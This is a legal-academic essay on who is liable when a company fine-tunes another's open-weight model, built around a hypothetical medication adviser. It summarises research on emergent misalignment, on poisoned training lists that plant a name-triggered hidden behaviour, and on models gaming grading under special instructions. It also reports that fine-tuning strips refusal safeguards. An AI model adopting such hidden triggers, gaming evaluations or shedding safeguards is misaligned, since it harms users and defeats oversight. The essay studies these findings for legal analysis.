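The recitals of the European Union's Directive, which explain its articles, suggest a narrower meaning of consent. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. The recital's example of consent is a maker of smart home appliances that agrees to let a third party supply software updates for them. But this passage is about integrating or connecting products, not modifying them, and an open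 licence expressly grants permission rather than merely not prohibiting something.

A stronger argument is that if every licence counted as consent, Article 8(2) would hardly apply to software except when the modifier had infringed copyright. Copyright law generally forbids people to adapt a program without permission, so most lawful modifiers of software have a licence of some kind. Such a narrow scope would be strange in a law that its drafters deliberately extended to software. Treating every licence as consent would also be hard to reconcile with recital 14, which exempts non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering research and innovation. Under that reading, a company that publishes its model openly would have more responsibility for other people's changes than one that forbids them.

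Consent should probably be read as requiring approval of a particular modification, or at least of a particular partner. Alder would consent if it reviewed and approved Birch's adviser, or ran a programme for certified medical versions. A general licence would not be enough. Services in which the developer keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model on a customer's data are harder to classify, because the developer makes the change but the customer decides what the model learns. Hacker and Holweg do not settle this point, because their conclusion that the original developer is usually not liable assumes that it no longer controls the modified model. The new rules are too recent for a court to have ruled on it.

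Alder could reduce the uncertainty by forbidding medical uses in its licence. A licence that forbids all modification is not open under the AI Act, so its developer may lose the Act's exemptions for open models without systemic risk. But according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission accepts reasonable restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A ban on medical uses would make it hard to say that Alder had consented to Birch's adviser. It would not protect Alder from a claim that its base model was already defective, because Article 15 of the Directive prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to injured people by contract.

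### The one-third compute line

The European Commission uses a much simpler test to decide the related question of when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model under the AI Act, and so takes on duties such as documenting it. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for harm on a very large scale). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third as much computation as went into training the original.

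Suppose Alder trained its model with 3×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Birch would then become a provider if its fine-tuning took 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning takes 10²⁰, it uses one hundred-thousandth of that amount.

A common formula estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. If Alder's model has 300 billion weights, its training covered about 17 trillion tokens, and Birch's fine-tuning covers about 56 million, or very roughly 40 million words. To reach the line, Birch would need more than five trillion tokens, far more text about medicines than it could collect.

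If Birch can't reasonably estimate how much computation Alder used, the Commission applies a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Alder used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the law presumes that its model has systemic risk, and the threshold is about 3.3×10²⁴. Birch used far less computation than that, too.

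The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies can fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This is a defensible way to decide who has to write documentation, because companies can check in advance whether they meet the threshold, and very small changes don't create a lot of paperwork.

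Training compute would be a poor test of who should compensate a patient. Birch's 10²⁰ operations are more than enough to teach a model a wrong dose or stop it refusing questions about overdoses. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in significant and unexpected ways. Some important changes, such as a new system prompt or an outdated drug database, use no training compute.

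The line also leaves gaps within the AI Act. Orrick points out that the Commission has not clearly settled who is responsible for a modification that falls below the line. The original provider seems to be responsible, even if it never learns of the change, unless the modifier puts its own name on the model. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require modifiers to provide reports and allow audits, but that would help Alder little if strangers can download its weights. It is also unclear whether a modifier has to add up its changes over time. If Birch retrained its adviser every year, each round might stay below the line while the total crossed it.

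The Directive does not require courts to adopt the one-third threshold, which comes from guidelines on documentation duties rather than a product safety rule about dangerous changes. If courts did use it as the threshold under Article 4(18), almost no fine-tuning would count as a substantial modification.

### Compute plus consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg keep the Commission's compute threshold but add a second criterion. Under their test, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or if a consequence scan shows that the change creates major risks. A consequence scan is a structured review of how a change could affect everyone concerned. They take the method from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection.

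In their classification, these changes are usually insubstantial:

- writing a new system prompt;
- connecting the model to ordinary documents through retrieval;
- light fine-tuning on well-chosen data.

A modification is usually treated as substantial if a company retrains a model for a new field, fine-tunes it on biased or risky data, adjusts it on a large scale using people's ratings of its answers, or disables its safeguards by altering its weights. Distillation produces a new model. Some other modifications can become substantial if a scan reveals a major risk, such as a system prompt that instructs the model to produce hate speech.

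The test gives more sensible results for assigning liability than compute alone. Birch fine-tuned a general-purpose model for medical use, where a wrong answer can kill, so the modification is substantial no matter how little compute it took.

The scan's weakness is that it relies on the modifier to judge its own change. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that fully testing every small change would be too much for many companies, so they settle for a scan. But a scan finds only the risks that someone thinks of. If Birch considers wrong doses but forgets overdoses, it may conclude in good faith that its change is minor. A court should not be bound by that conclusion, since the Directive's definition depends on whether the risk actually increased.

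They also allow a modification to count as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, as long as the reduced risks are the ones that matter most for the model's intended purpose. This is a reasonable way for regulators to avoid punishing improvements, but it works less well for compensation. An adviser that makes fewer mistakes overall but has begun to explain lethal doses is safer for most patients, yet the person who sues will be one of the few for whom it is more dangerous.

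### A model bill that keeps the developer liable

A US proposal starts from the opposite presumption. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model (a broadly capable model that could cause death or serious harm without human control) is its manufacturer. The developer loses that status only if someone else has substantially altered the model and the alteration is the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold a person responsible.

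To count as substantial, an alteration has to change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The bill excludes routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering and retrieval, as well as any modification the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The developer has to prove that it is more likely than not that a substantial alteration occurred and that it caused the harm.

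Under the EU Directive, substantial modification makes the modifier a manufacturer too, and the original manufacturer needs a separate defence. The bill instead makes substantial modification a defence for the original developer. If a court finds that Birch's change was not substantial, the finding may help Birch in Europe, but under the bill it would hurt Alder. It would not clear Birch of liability under the bill, which can also make those who distribute or deploy a model jointly liable.

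The Directive's definition gives Alder an incentive to leave medical uses out of its risk assessment. The bill removes that incentive because the test is what Alder could reasonably have foreseen, not what it wrote down. The burden of proof is easy to justify if the developer has the training data and test results, but it is less fair if Alder has to prove what happened inside an adviser that Birch trained privately and never disclosed.

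For open-weight models, the exclusions may nearly eliminate the exception. Anyone who publishes weights knows that people will be able to fine-tune them, remove the safeguards and combine them with other models. A strict court could find that Alder should have known about nearly any modification. A more generous court could limit the exclusion to specific kinds of change, so that an alteration using a technique unknown at release would still qualify for the exception. The bill does not define "routine" fine-tuning, so much of the litigation would probably be about what that word means.

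Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects to treating fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because it changes what a model will do and how risky it is instead of just drawing on abilities the model already has, and would base responsibility on who has control. That test points to Birch, which chose the data, the purpose and the moment of release, none of which Alder controlled. But Alder may have foreseen changes that it could no longer prevent. That foresight would carry more weight under the bill than under Zhang's approach, which emphasizes what the modifier controlled.

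### Applying the tests to four changes

The table compares Birch's adviser with three other possible changes to Alder's model. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The entries for the Directive assume that an open licence does not count as consent.

| Change | The Directive's two conditions | One-third compute line | Hacker and Holweg | The model bill |
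|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's medication adviser | Probably substantial, unless Alder assessed this use | Far below | Substantial | Probably not substantial |
| Merged model | Substantial if the merger adds an unforeseen risk | Below, unless the other model's training counts | Depends on the scan | Probably not substantial |
| Distilled model | A new product, so no modification | Does not fit | A new model | Unclear |
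| Safeguards removed by fine-tuning | Substantial, unless Alder's assessment covered it | Far below | Substantial | Probably not substantial |

Counting compute works poorly for the merged model. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computation, but training the second model may have taken 2×10²⁵ operations. The merger is well over Alder's threshold of 10²⁵ if that figure counts as part of the modification, and far below it otherwise. It is also unclear which of the two models is the original. The Directive's conditions don't depend on compute, but a court would have to compare the result with both source models, and a merger of two harmless models could still behave in a way that neither developer had assessed. The defence for unaffected parts is particularly hard to apply here, since averaging changes every weight on which the two models differ.

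A company that trains a new model by distilling Alder's has not modified Alder's product, so neither Article 8(2) nor the defence in Article 11(1)(g) applies. The company is the manufacturer of its own model. That model does not contain Alder's weights, so it is hard to call Alder the manufacturer of a component, even if the new model has learned the mistakes of Alder's model. The result is less certain under the bill. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the developer of any base model "from which the model was derived" is also a manufacturer, and a court could decide that a distilled model derives from the model whose outputs it was trained on.

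Removing safeguards shows most clearly how the meaning of "foreseen" can decide a case. Alder knew that people would remove them. If that knowledge is enough to make the change foreseen, the change is not substantial under the Directive. The company that removed the safeguards and sold the result would then not be a manufacturer under Article 8(2), even though it deliberately made the model more dangerous. Under the envelope reading, the company would be a manufacturer unless Alder had assessed the model without its safeguards and found it safe. This difference is a good reason to prefer the envelope reading.

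If Birch removed safeguards by accident when it trained the model on pharmacy records, the classification stays the same, because none of the four tests depends on intent.

If Birch is the manufacturer of the adviser, the patient can sue Birch under the Directive. Alder may also be liable if the bad advice came from a flaw already in the base model.

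## Tracing a harmful behaviour to the base model or to the modification

Hacker and Holweg suggest tracing the source of a model's bad advice by keeping a copy of the base model and checking whether it gives the same advice. If the base model behaves well under standard test conditions, they consider it reasonable to blame whoever customised it. This comparison works for many flaws, and a court that has both versions should start with it, but it can mislead when a flaw depends on contributions from more than one company.

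### Running the comparison

A court's expert would need exact copies of the weights Alder released in January 2027 and of the adviser Birch released in March 2029. The expert would collect, say, 10,000 dosing questions like those Cedar's doctors ask, and give each one to both versions with the same instructions, reference documents and settings. Pharmacists would mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.

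Suppose they find dangerous doses in 2 of the 10,000 answers from Alder's model and 60 of the 10,000 from Birch's. Another 10,000 questions would give somewhat different totals, partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. The interval is about 0.2 to 7 dangerous answers per 10,000 for Alder's model and about 46 to 77 for Birch's. The best estimate is that Birch's version makes this mistake 30 times as often. That ratio is uncertain because Alder's model made only two mistakes, but it is very unlikely to be below eight.

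The calculation treats every question as separate evidence. If the expert had instead asked 100 questions 100 times each, all 60 failures might concern a single drug, and the intervals would be much too narrow. Marking errors can also distort the totals, since a pharmacist who wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand would add about ten false failures to each, five times the number of real failures from Alder's model.

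Refusals can also distort the result. If Alder's model declined to answer 9,000 of the questions, its two mistakes came from only 1,000 answers, so its error rate was ten times what it appeared to be. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) address this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* with EMERGE, a set of tests that compares models before and after fine-tuning. They count refusals and incoherent answers separately, and they test general ability, because a model that has become worse at everything will also get more doses wrong.

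They also train a control model for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, using the same questions but good answers. Birch's equivalent would be Alder's model fine-tuned on the same pharmacy questions after a pharmacist had corrected the answers. If that version gave 5 dangerous doses in 10,000, the errors in Birch's records would probably have caused the other 55. If it gave 55, almost any medical fine-tuning might have damaged Alder's model, and Birch could argue that the base model was unusually fragile.

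### From an error rate to one patient

The invented figures are good evidence about this kind of mistake. If fine-tuning added errors and corrected none, 58 of the 60 dangerous answers, or 97%, would not have occurred with Alder's model. Even if the fine-tuned model's true error rate were only eight times that of Alder's model, the share would be about 88%. An English or American civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, could find this persuasive, but many continental courts demand more certainty.

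But the totals don't show whether the answer this patient received was one of the 58 or one of the 2. The overall figure of 97% may not apply to this patient either. If both of Alder's errors concerned people with kidney disease, and only three of Birch's did, the relevant comparison for a kidney patient is 2 against 3. Fine-tuning then explains only a third of the errors, and an estimate based on so few cases is very unreliable.

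The original conversation would be better evidence. If Cedar kept the question, the documents the adviser retrieved and the settings it used, the expert could run the same question 10,000 times through each version. Suppose Birch's adviser repeats the dangerous dose 400 times and Alder's model never does. The true rate for Alder's model may not be zero, but by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) it is probably below 3 in 10,000. A gap that large on the patient's own question would be much stronger evidence than a difference between averages.

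Such logs may not exist for open-weight models. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer selling access through its own service can record how people use its model, while the victim of an attack carried out with downloaded weights may struggle to show which model the attacker used. Developers therefore have a reason to release open weights, the riskier option, because causation is harder to prove. Cedar's patient is better placed than such a victim, because the clinic knows which adviser it used.

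### Fine-tuning with unexpected side effects

Birch's fine-tuning could be the cause even if, as Birch might object, its pharmacy records contained no dangerous doses. The explanation could be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

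Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences. Given a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

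GPT-4o again became misaligned, but most of the 12 open models did not. Each open model was trained twice, from different random starting conditions. Two became misaligned both times, and three only once. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. This is less surprising, because some of the test sentences were about harm and safety.

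The three inconsistent models matter for evidence because Birch could repeat its fine-tuning with the same data and base model and get a safe adviser the second time. A court therefore needs the weights Birch actually released, and a record of how Birch made them is a poor substitute.

The choice of base model can affect the result even more than chance does. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same 13 datasets. For each kind of misbehaviour, they measured the increase in its rate as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may be low because their adapters reached only part of that model's unusual architecture, rather than because the model is safer. They also trained each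 combination of model and dataset only once. Still, the differences are large enough for Birch to argue that its records would have done little harm to a different base model.

An expert could test that argument by fine-tuning a comparable model on Birch's records. If that model then gave dangerous doses in only 4 of 10,000 answers, the 60 failures would come from the combination of Alder's model and Birch's data rather than from either alone.

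Research on models' internal activity gives Birch some support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They broke the activity down into about 2.1 million features, ranked these by how much more active they had become, and strengthened or weakened the top-ranked ones. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

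*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after harmless fine-tuning on the same subjects. Strengthening a single feature in one of the harmlessly trained models raised its share of misaligned answers to 62%. The basis for the bad behaviour seems to have been in these models before any harmful fine-tuning.

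Vetter and colleagues traced such features to web stories about villains and domination, using a public collection of text because the models' training data are secret. But training a model on those stories did not reliably make it misaligned, so a lawyer who found similar stories in Alder's training data would have shown where the model could have learned about villains, but not what caused the patient's injury.

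Two other studies suggest that the original developer's work affects how fine-tuning turns out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them control every stage of training. When they included more misaligned examples in the original training, misalignment from later fine-tuning on a difficult task spread further. The sequences had no harmful meaning, so this result shows how original training could interact with later fine-tuning, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

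Alder can reasonably reply that every model trained on a broad range of human writing learns patterns from writing about villains. A feature that nearly all base models share is hard to call a defect in one of them, and it did no harm until Birch's training strengthened it. The reply would be weaker if ordinary fine-tuning affected Alder's model much more strongly than it affected competing models.

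An expert can also try to undo the modification. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and identified the five attention heads that contributed most to the change in each copy. When they replaced the output of those heads with the base model's, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. This comes close to a direct test of what would have happened without the modification, but the evidence comes from only nine questions, and the medical copy, which is most like Birch's adviser, improved least.

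The effect is also less stable than the early reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good answers, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. An expert who builds a control version of Birch's adviser should therefore match the corrected answers to the originals in length and style. Otherwise, any difference between the versions may be due to length or style rather than medical content.

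If the patient sues for negligence, a court will also ask whether Birch could have avoided the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and checked each one. In five of the seven affected runs trained on insecure code, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was supposed to learn. In the runs trained on reckless medical advice, this never worked. Checking intermediate versions is easy enough to expect of Birch, but a court should not assume that it would have prevented the harm to the patient.

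### Harmless data that become harmful in a mixture

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward case for the comparison test. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never on the control questions.

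Longer training alone does not explain the effect of the clean lists. Training on the original 5,000 examples for the same number of steps had no effect, and training on 20 times as many such examples without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples.

Their explanation is that each of the original lists has two features that could account for the German: the number task and the name. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature. An ordinary question contains the name but not the task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple formula captures the idea:

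$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $L$ is the strength of the hidden behaviour when the name appears, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ is how closely the poisoned and clean examples match, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists are added. With no poisoned lists, the result is zero however many clean ones there are. They chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the good fit with the measured 0% and 72% does not independently confirm the formula.

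The effect was smaller when the experiment used more serious behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under an instruction to care only about passing. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester who did not know about the special instruction would not have noticed the change.

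These experiments fine-tuned small models on poisoned and clean data mixed together in a single round, so they do not show that a flaw planted in Alder's original training would become active when Birch later added clean data. They apply more closely to a dispute between two of Birch's suppliers. Suppose one hospital provides 5,000 subtly flawed records that all use its own template, and another provides 100,000 sound records in a similar format without the template. An expert who trains a separate copy on each hospital's records may find both copies safe, even though the adviser trained on the mixture gives dangerous advice whenever the template appears.

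Comparing the finished adviser with Alder's base model would show that the problem arose during Birch's fine-tuning, if the test questions included the template. It would not show which hospital's records were responsible. To find that out, the expert has to train four versions: one with neither set of records, one with each set alone and one with both.

### But-for causation and its substitutes

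The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's contribution. Under this test, both hospitals' records are causes, because the adviser would have been safe if either set had been missing. The law does not require a cause to be sufficient by itself; a spark, for example, can cause a fire that also needed oxygen.

The second hospital will say that it supplied good records and did nothing wrong, which is a sound defence in negligence. Ramakrishnan explains that a claimant must show that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, and supplying accurate records is not careless. Birch would find this argument harder to make because it chose the mixture and could have tested the result.

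But-for causation fails in the opposite situation, when each contribution would have been enough alone. Suppose Alder's model already recommends a dangerous dose of some drug, and Birch's records independently teach the same mistake. The adviser would still recommend that dose if either error were removed, so each company can say that its own error made no difference. The comparison test would also mislead, because the original and modified versions would fail equally often, making it appear that Birch had not contributed.

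The same problem arises in a textbook example where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Some American courts ask instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. Under a more exact alternative, the NESS test, a defendant's contribution is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Alder's error and a doctor who follows the advice are together enough to injure the patient, and that set would not be sufficient without the error. The same reasoning applies to Birch, so both are causes.

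In other cases, only one party caused the harm but nobody can prove which. English courts sometimes accept proof that a defendant materially contributed to the harm or, in a narrow group of cases, to the risk of it. Ramakrishnan cites the American litigation over the drug DES, in which courts allowed market-share liability, so each manufacturer paid according to its share of sales. This approach suits makers of interchangeable products, but it would work badly for Alder and Birch because they contributed different things to the same product.

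Even if Birch carelessly skipped a test on kidney patients, the patient must also show that the test would have led Birch to fix the adviser or hold it back. Some scholars think AI's opacity will defeat many negligence claims at this point. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. Many courts presume that people would have followed a warning if the manufacturer had given one. In *Zuchowicz*, a federal appeals court went further and said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, a court may infer that the negligence caused such an accident when one happens.

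In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), for example, a ship's captain decided not to go back for a crew member last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed the disappearance. Nobody could show that a search would probably have succeeded, but the court awarded full damages. By this reasoning, a company that skips an obvious safety test should not benefit from uncertainty about what the test would have found. The argument is weaker if the company tested carefully and the uncertainty comes from the technology itself.

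### Proving the origin under the Directive

In the EU, the patient may not need to trace the flaw. If Birch is the adviser's manufacturer under the Directive, it must compensate the patient whether the dangerous dose came from its fine-tuning or from Alder's model. The flaw's origin matters if Birch is insolvent, if the patient also sues Alder, or if Birch tries to recover part of the compensation from Alder.

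Alder's main defence would be Article 11(1)(c), that the defect probably arose after release. A result of 2 against 60 would strongly support it. But if the failures came from a combination of Alder's model and Birch's training, the court would have to decide what the defect was. If Birch's training activated a planted trigger, the flaw already existed in January 2027, and the defence should fail. If Birch's data strengthened a feature found in nearly every base model, the dangerous behaviour arose later, and the defence should succeed.

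To run the comparison, the patient needs evidence that the companies hold. Under Article 9, a court can order them to disclose it, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets, so it might let an independent expert test the weights without giving the patient a copy. It can also order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful because the weights are a file of 300 billion numbers.

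If Birch fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the adviser was defective. The court must also presume this if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, such as the adviser recommending a hundred times the normal dose. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, such as organ damage after an excessive dose of a drug known to harm that organ.

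These rules help Alder less, because Article 9 covers disclosure between the claimant and a defendant, not between two defendants. If Alder needs a copy of Birch's adviser to prove that the defect arose later, it must rely on national procedure.

The rules also apply only to evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". Birch could say that it deleted the 2029 weights in 2031, when it released a new version. Article 9 does not specify what companies must keep, and national courts may disagree about whether an innocent deletion counts as a failure to disclose. Alder's weights are less likely to be lost, because other people will have downloaded them.

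### Keeping the evidence

Storing the weights is cheap, since a model with 300 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 600 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. The company can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, so that anyone can later confirm that a stored copy is unaltered. Besides the weights, Birch should keep its training data and the settings it used, and Cedar should keep its system prompt, its drug database and the conversations themselves, subject to medical privacy rules.

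Hacker and Holweg recommend a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and joint testing of the base and modified versions. If an independent body held reference copies of both, an expert could compare them even after one of the companies had closed. Privately fine-tuned models would be harder to include than open ones, because modifiers may regard their weights as their most valuable secret. A sealed copy that only a court can open would partly address that concern.

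The model bill by Tsalidis requires frontier developers to keep records for at least six years after a model's release or deployment, including test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour. If a developer cannot produce them, the court may assume that the records would have counted against the developer. Counted from Alder's release, the minimum period ends in January 2033, about a year before the patient's injury at the earliest. The bill does not expressly list the model's weights among these records. The court's assumption also concerns only whether the model was defective, not whether the developer or a modifier caused the defect. Zhang would require records to be kept when third parties fine-tune a model. This addresses a more likely gap, because the modified version is usually the one that outsiders cannot obtain.

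None of these records will help if nobody knows which base model to compare. In March 2026 the coding tool Cursor was using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without disclosing it. If Birch did the same with Alder's model, the patient might never learn that there was a second company to sue.

An expert who has both sets of weights can usually recognise the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to shift weights only slightly, so two large models whose weights nearly match throughout are almost certainly related. The task is much harder if Birch keeps the adviser on its own servers and outsiders see only its answers. They can look for shared quirks, such as the same rare mistakes, but models trained on similar text may share these by coincidence, and a distilled model may share them too. The patient's lawyers would do better to request Birch's training records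 under Article 9, which should name the model Birch started from.

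## The original developer's responsibility for changes made by others

Suppose the tests show that Alder's model refused questions about overdoses when Alder released it, and that Birch's fine-tuning removed those refusals by accident. The patient came to harm in 2034 by acting on an answer that the original model would not have given. The dangerous behaviour began with Birch, but Alder could still be liable in negligence if it was careless to release a model that other people could so easily make dangerous. The argument has three premises:

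1. Alder could foresee that other people would remove its safeguards, deliberately or by accident.
2. Alder could have taken useful precautions before the release, and did not.
3. Another person's wrongful act does not free Alder from liability if the likelihood of such an act is what made the release careless.

If all three are true, Alder shares liability with whoever changed the model.

### What Alder could foresee

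Alder would struggle to deny that it expected some people to remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour, as Birch's fine-tuning did.

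Alder could answer that it foresaw changes in general but not this one. Ramakrishnan gives this objection some weight, because people can modify and misuse a general-purpose model in far more ways than a model built for one task. But negligence law doesn't usually require a defendant to foresee the exact course of events. In a 1963 Scottish case, workers had left a manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. On appeal, the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, Alder needs only to have foreseen that a version without refusals might give someone dangerous advice.

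It is harder to show that Alder should have expected carelessness from a company like Birch. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a developer's model under a contract and negligently fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable too, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

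But that developer chose its partner and could ask about its plans, whereas Alder let anyone download its model. If 1,000 companies fine-tune the model and each has a 1% chance of doing so carelessly, the probability that at least one is careless is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. Alder has no reason to suspect Birch in particular, but it can be almost certain that some company will make the kind of mistake Birch made.

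Even this near-certainty does not make Alder liable. A dealer who sells 1,000 cars can be just as sure that some buyers will drive badly, yet American courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a driving licence. Otherwise, sellers of ordinary, useful things would pay for a large share of the accidents their customers cause. Liability therefore depends on whether Alder could reasonably have done more before releasing the model, or should not have released it at all.

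### What precautions achieve

Most of Alder's opportunities to reduce the risk come before release. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues discuss four kinds of precaution that a developer can take before full release:

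- leaving dangerous material out of the training data;
- training the model to resist later tampering;
- testing how dangerous the model becomes after tampering;
- releasing the model in stages, starting with limited access.

The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to have a lasting effect when it removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, and one attempt to use it on gpt-oss did not work.

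Casper and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones. They give the example of hacking, because defending a computer takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

Alder would face the same difficulty with medicine. A pharmacist has to know which doses are lethal to avoid prescribing them, and a model that had never read about overdoses would probably be worse at recommending safe doses. A court should therefore not expect Alder to have filtered toxicology out of the training data.

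Developers can reply more generally that no precaution would have worked. Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so a developer can at best make this laborious. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, explain how a developer could use this as a defence to negligence, by arguing that it cannot be careless to omit a permanent safeguard if nobody knows how to build one.

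Removable safeguards still prevent many harms, so a developer that leaves them out has omitted a useful precaution. A court could also decide that the release itself was unreasonable if the developer knew that it could neither control misuse nor reverse the release. This second standard is much more demanding, because every release of open weights is irreversible. It makes sense only for models whose dangers outweigh the benefits of release.

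The defence is weaker when a safeguard is lost by accident, as in Birch's case, than when someone removes it deliberately. A safeguard that a determined attacker could remove in a week might well survive ordinary medical fine-tuning. The patient would still have to show that a sturdier safeguard would have prevented the injury. An expert could test this by adding such a safeguard to Alder's model, fine-tuning the model on Birch's records and checking whether it still refused questions about overdoses.

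Testing seems the easiest precaution to demand. Before release, Alder could have fine-tuned its own model on harmless data from a few professions, counted how many refusals disappeared, and published the results. This would have cost very little compared with training the model, and Birch would have known to run the same check. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that the best ways to bring out a model's capabilities may become known only after its release. A court should therefore judge Alder's tests by what was possible in January 2027, not by what experts know in 2034.

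### Superseding cause

Alder will also argue that Birch's mistake, not the release, caused the injury. In American law, a superseding cause is a later act that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. A later party's carelessness seldom qualifies if it was foreseeable. The Washington Supreme Court took this view of building owners' failure to deal with a contractor's bad work.

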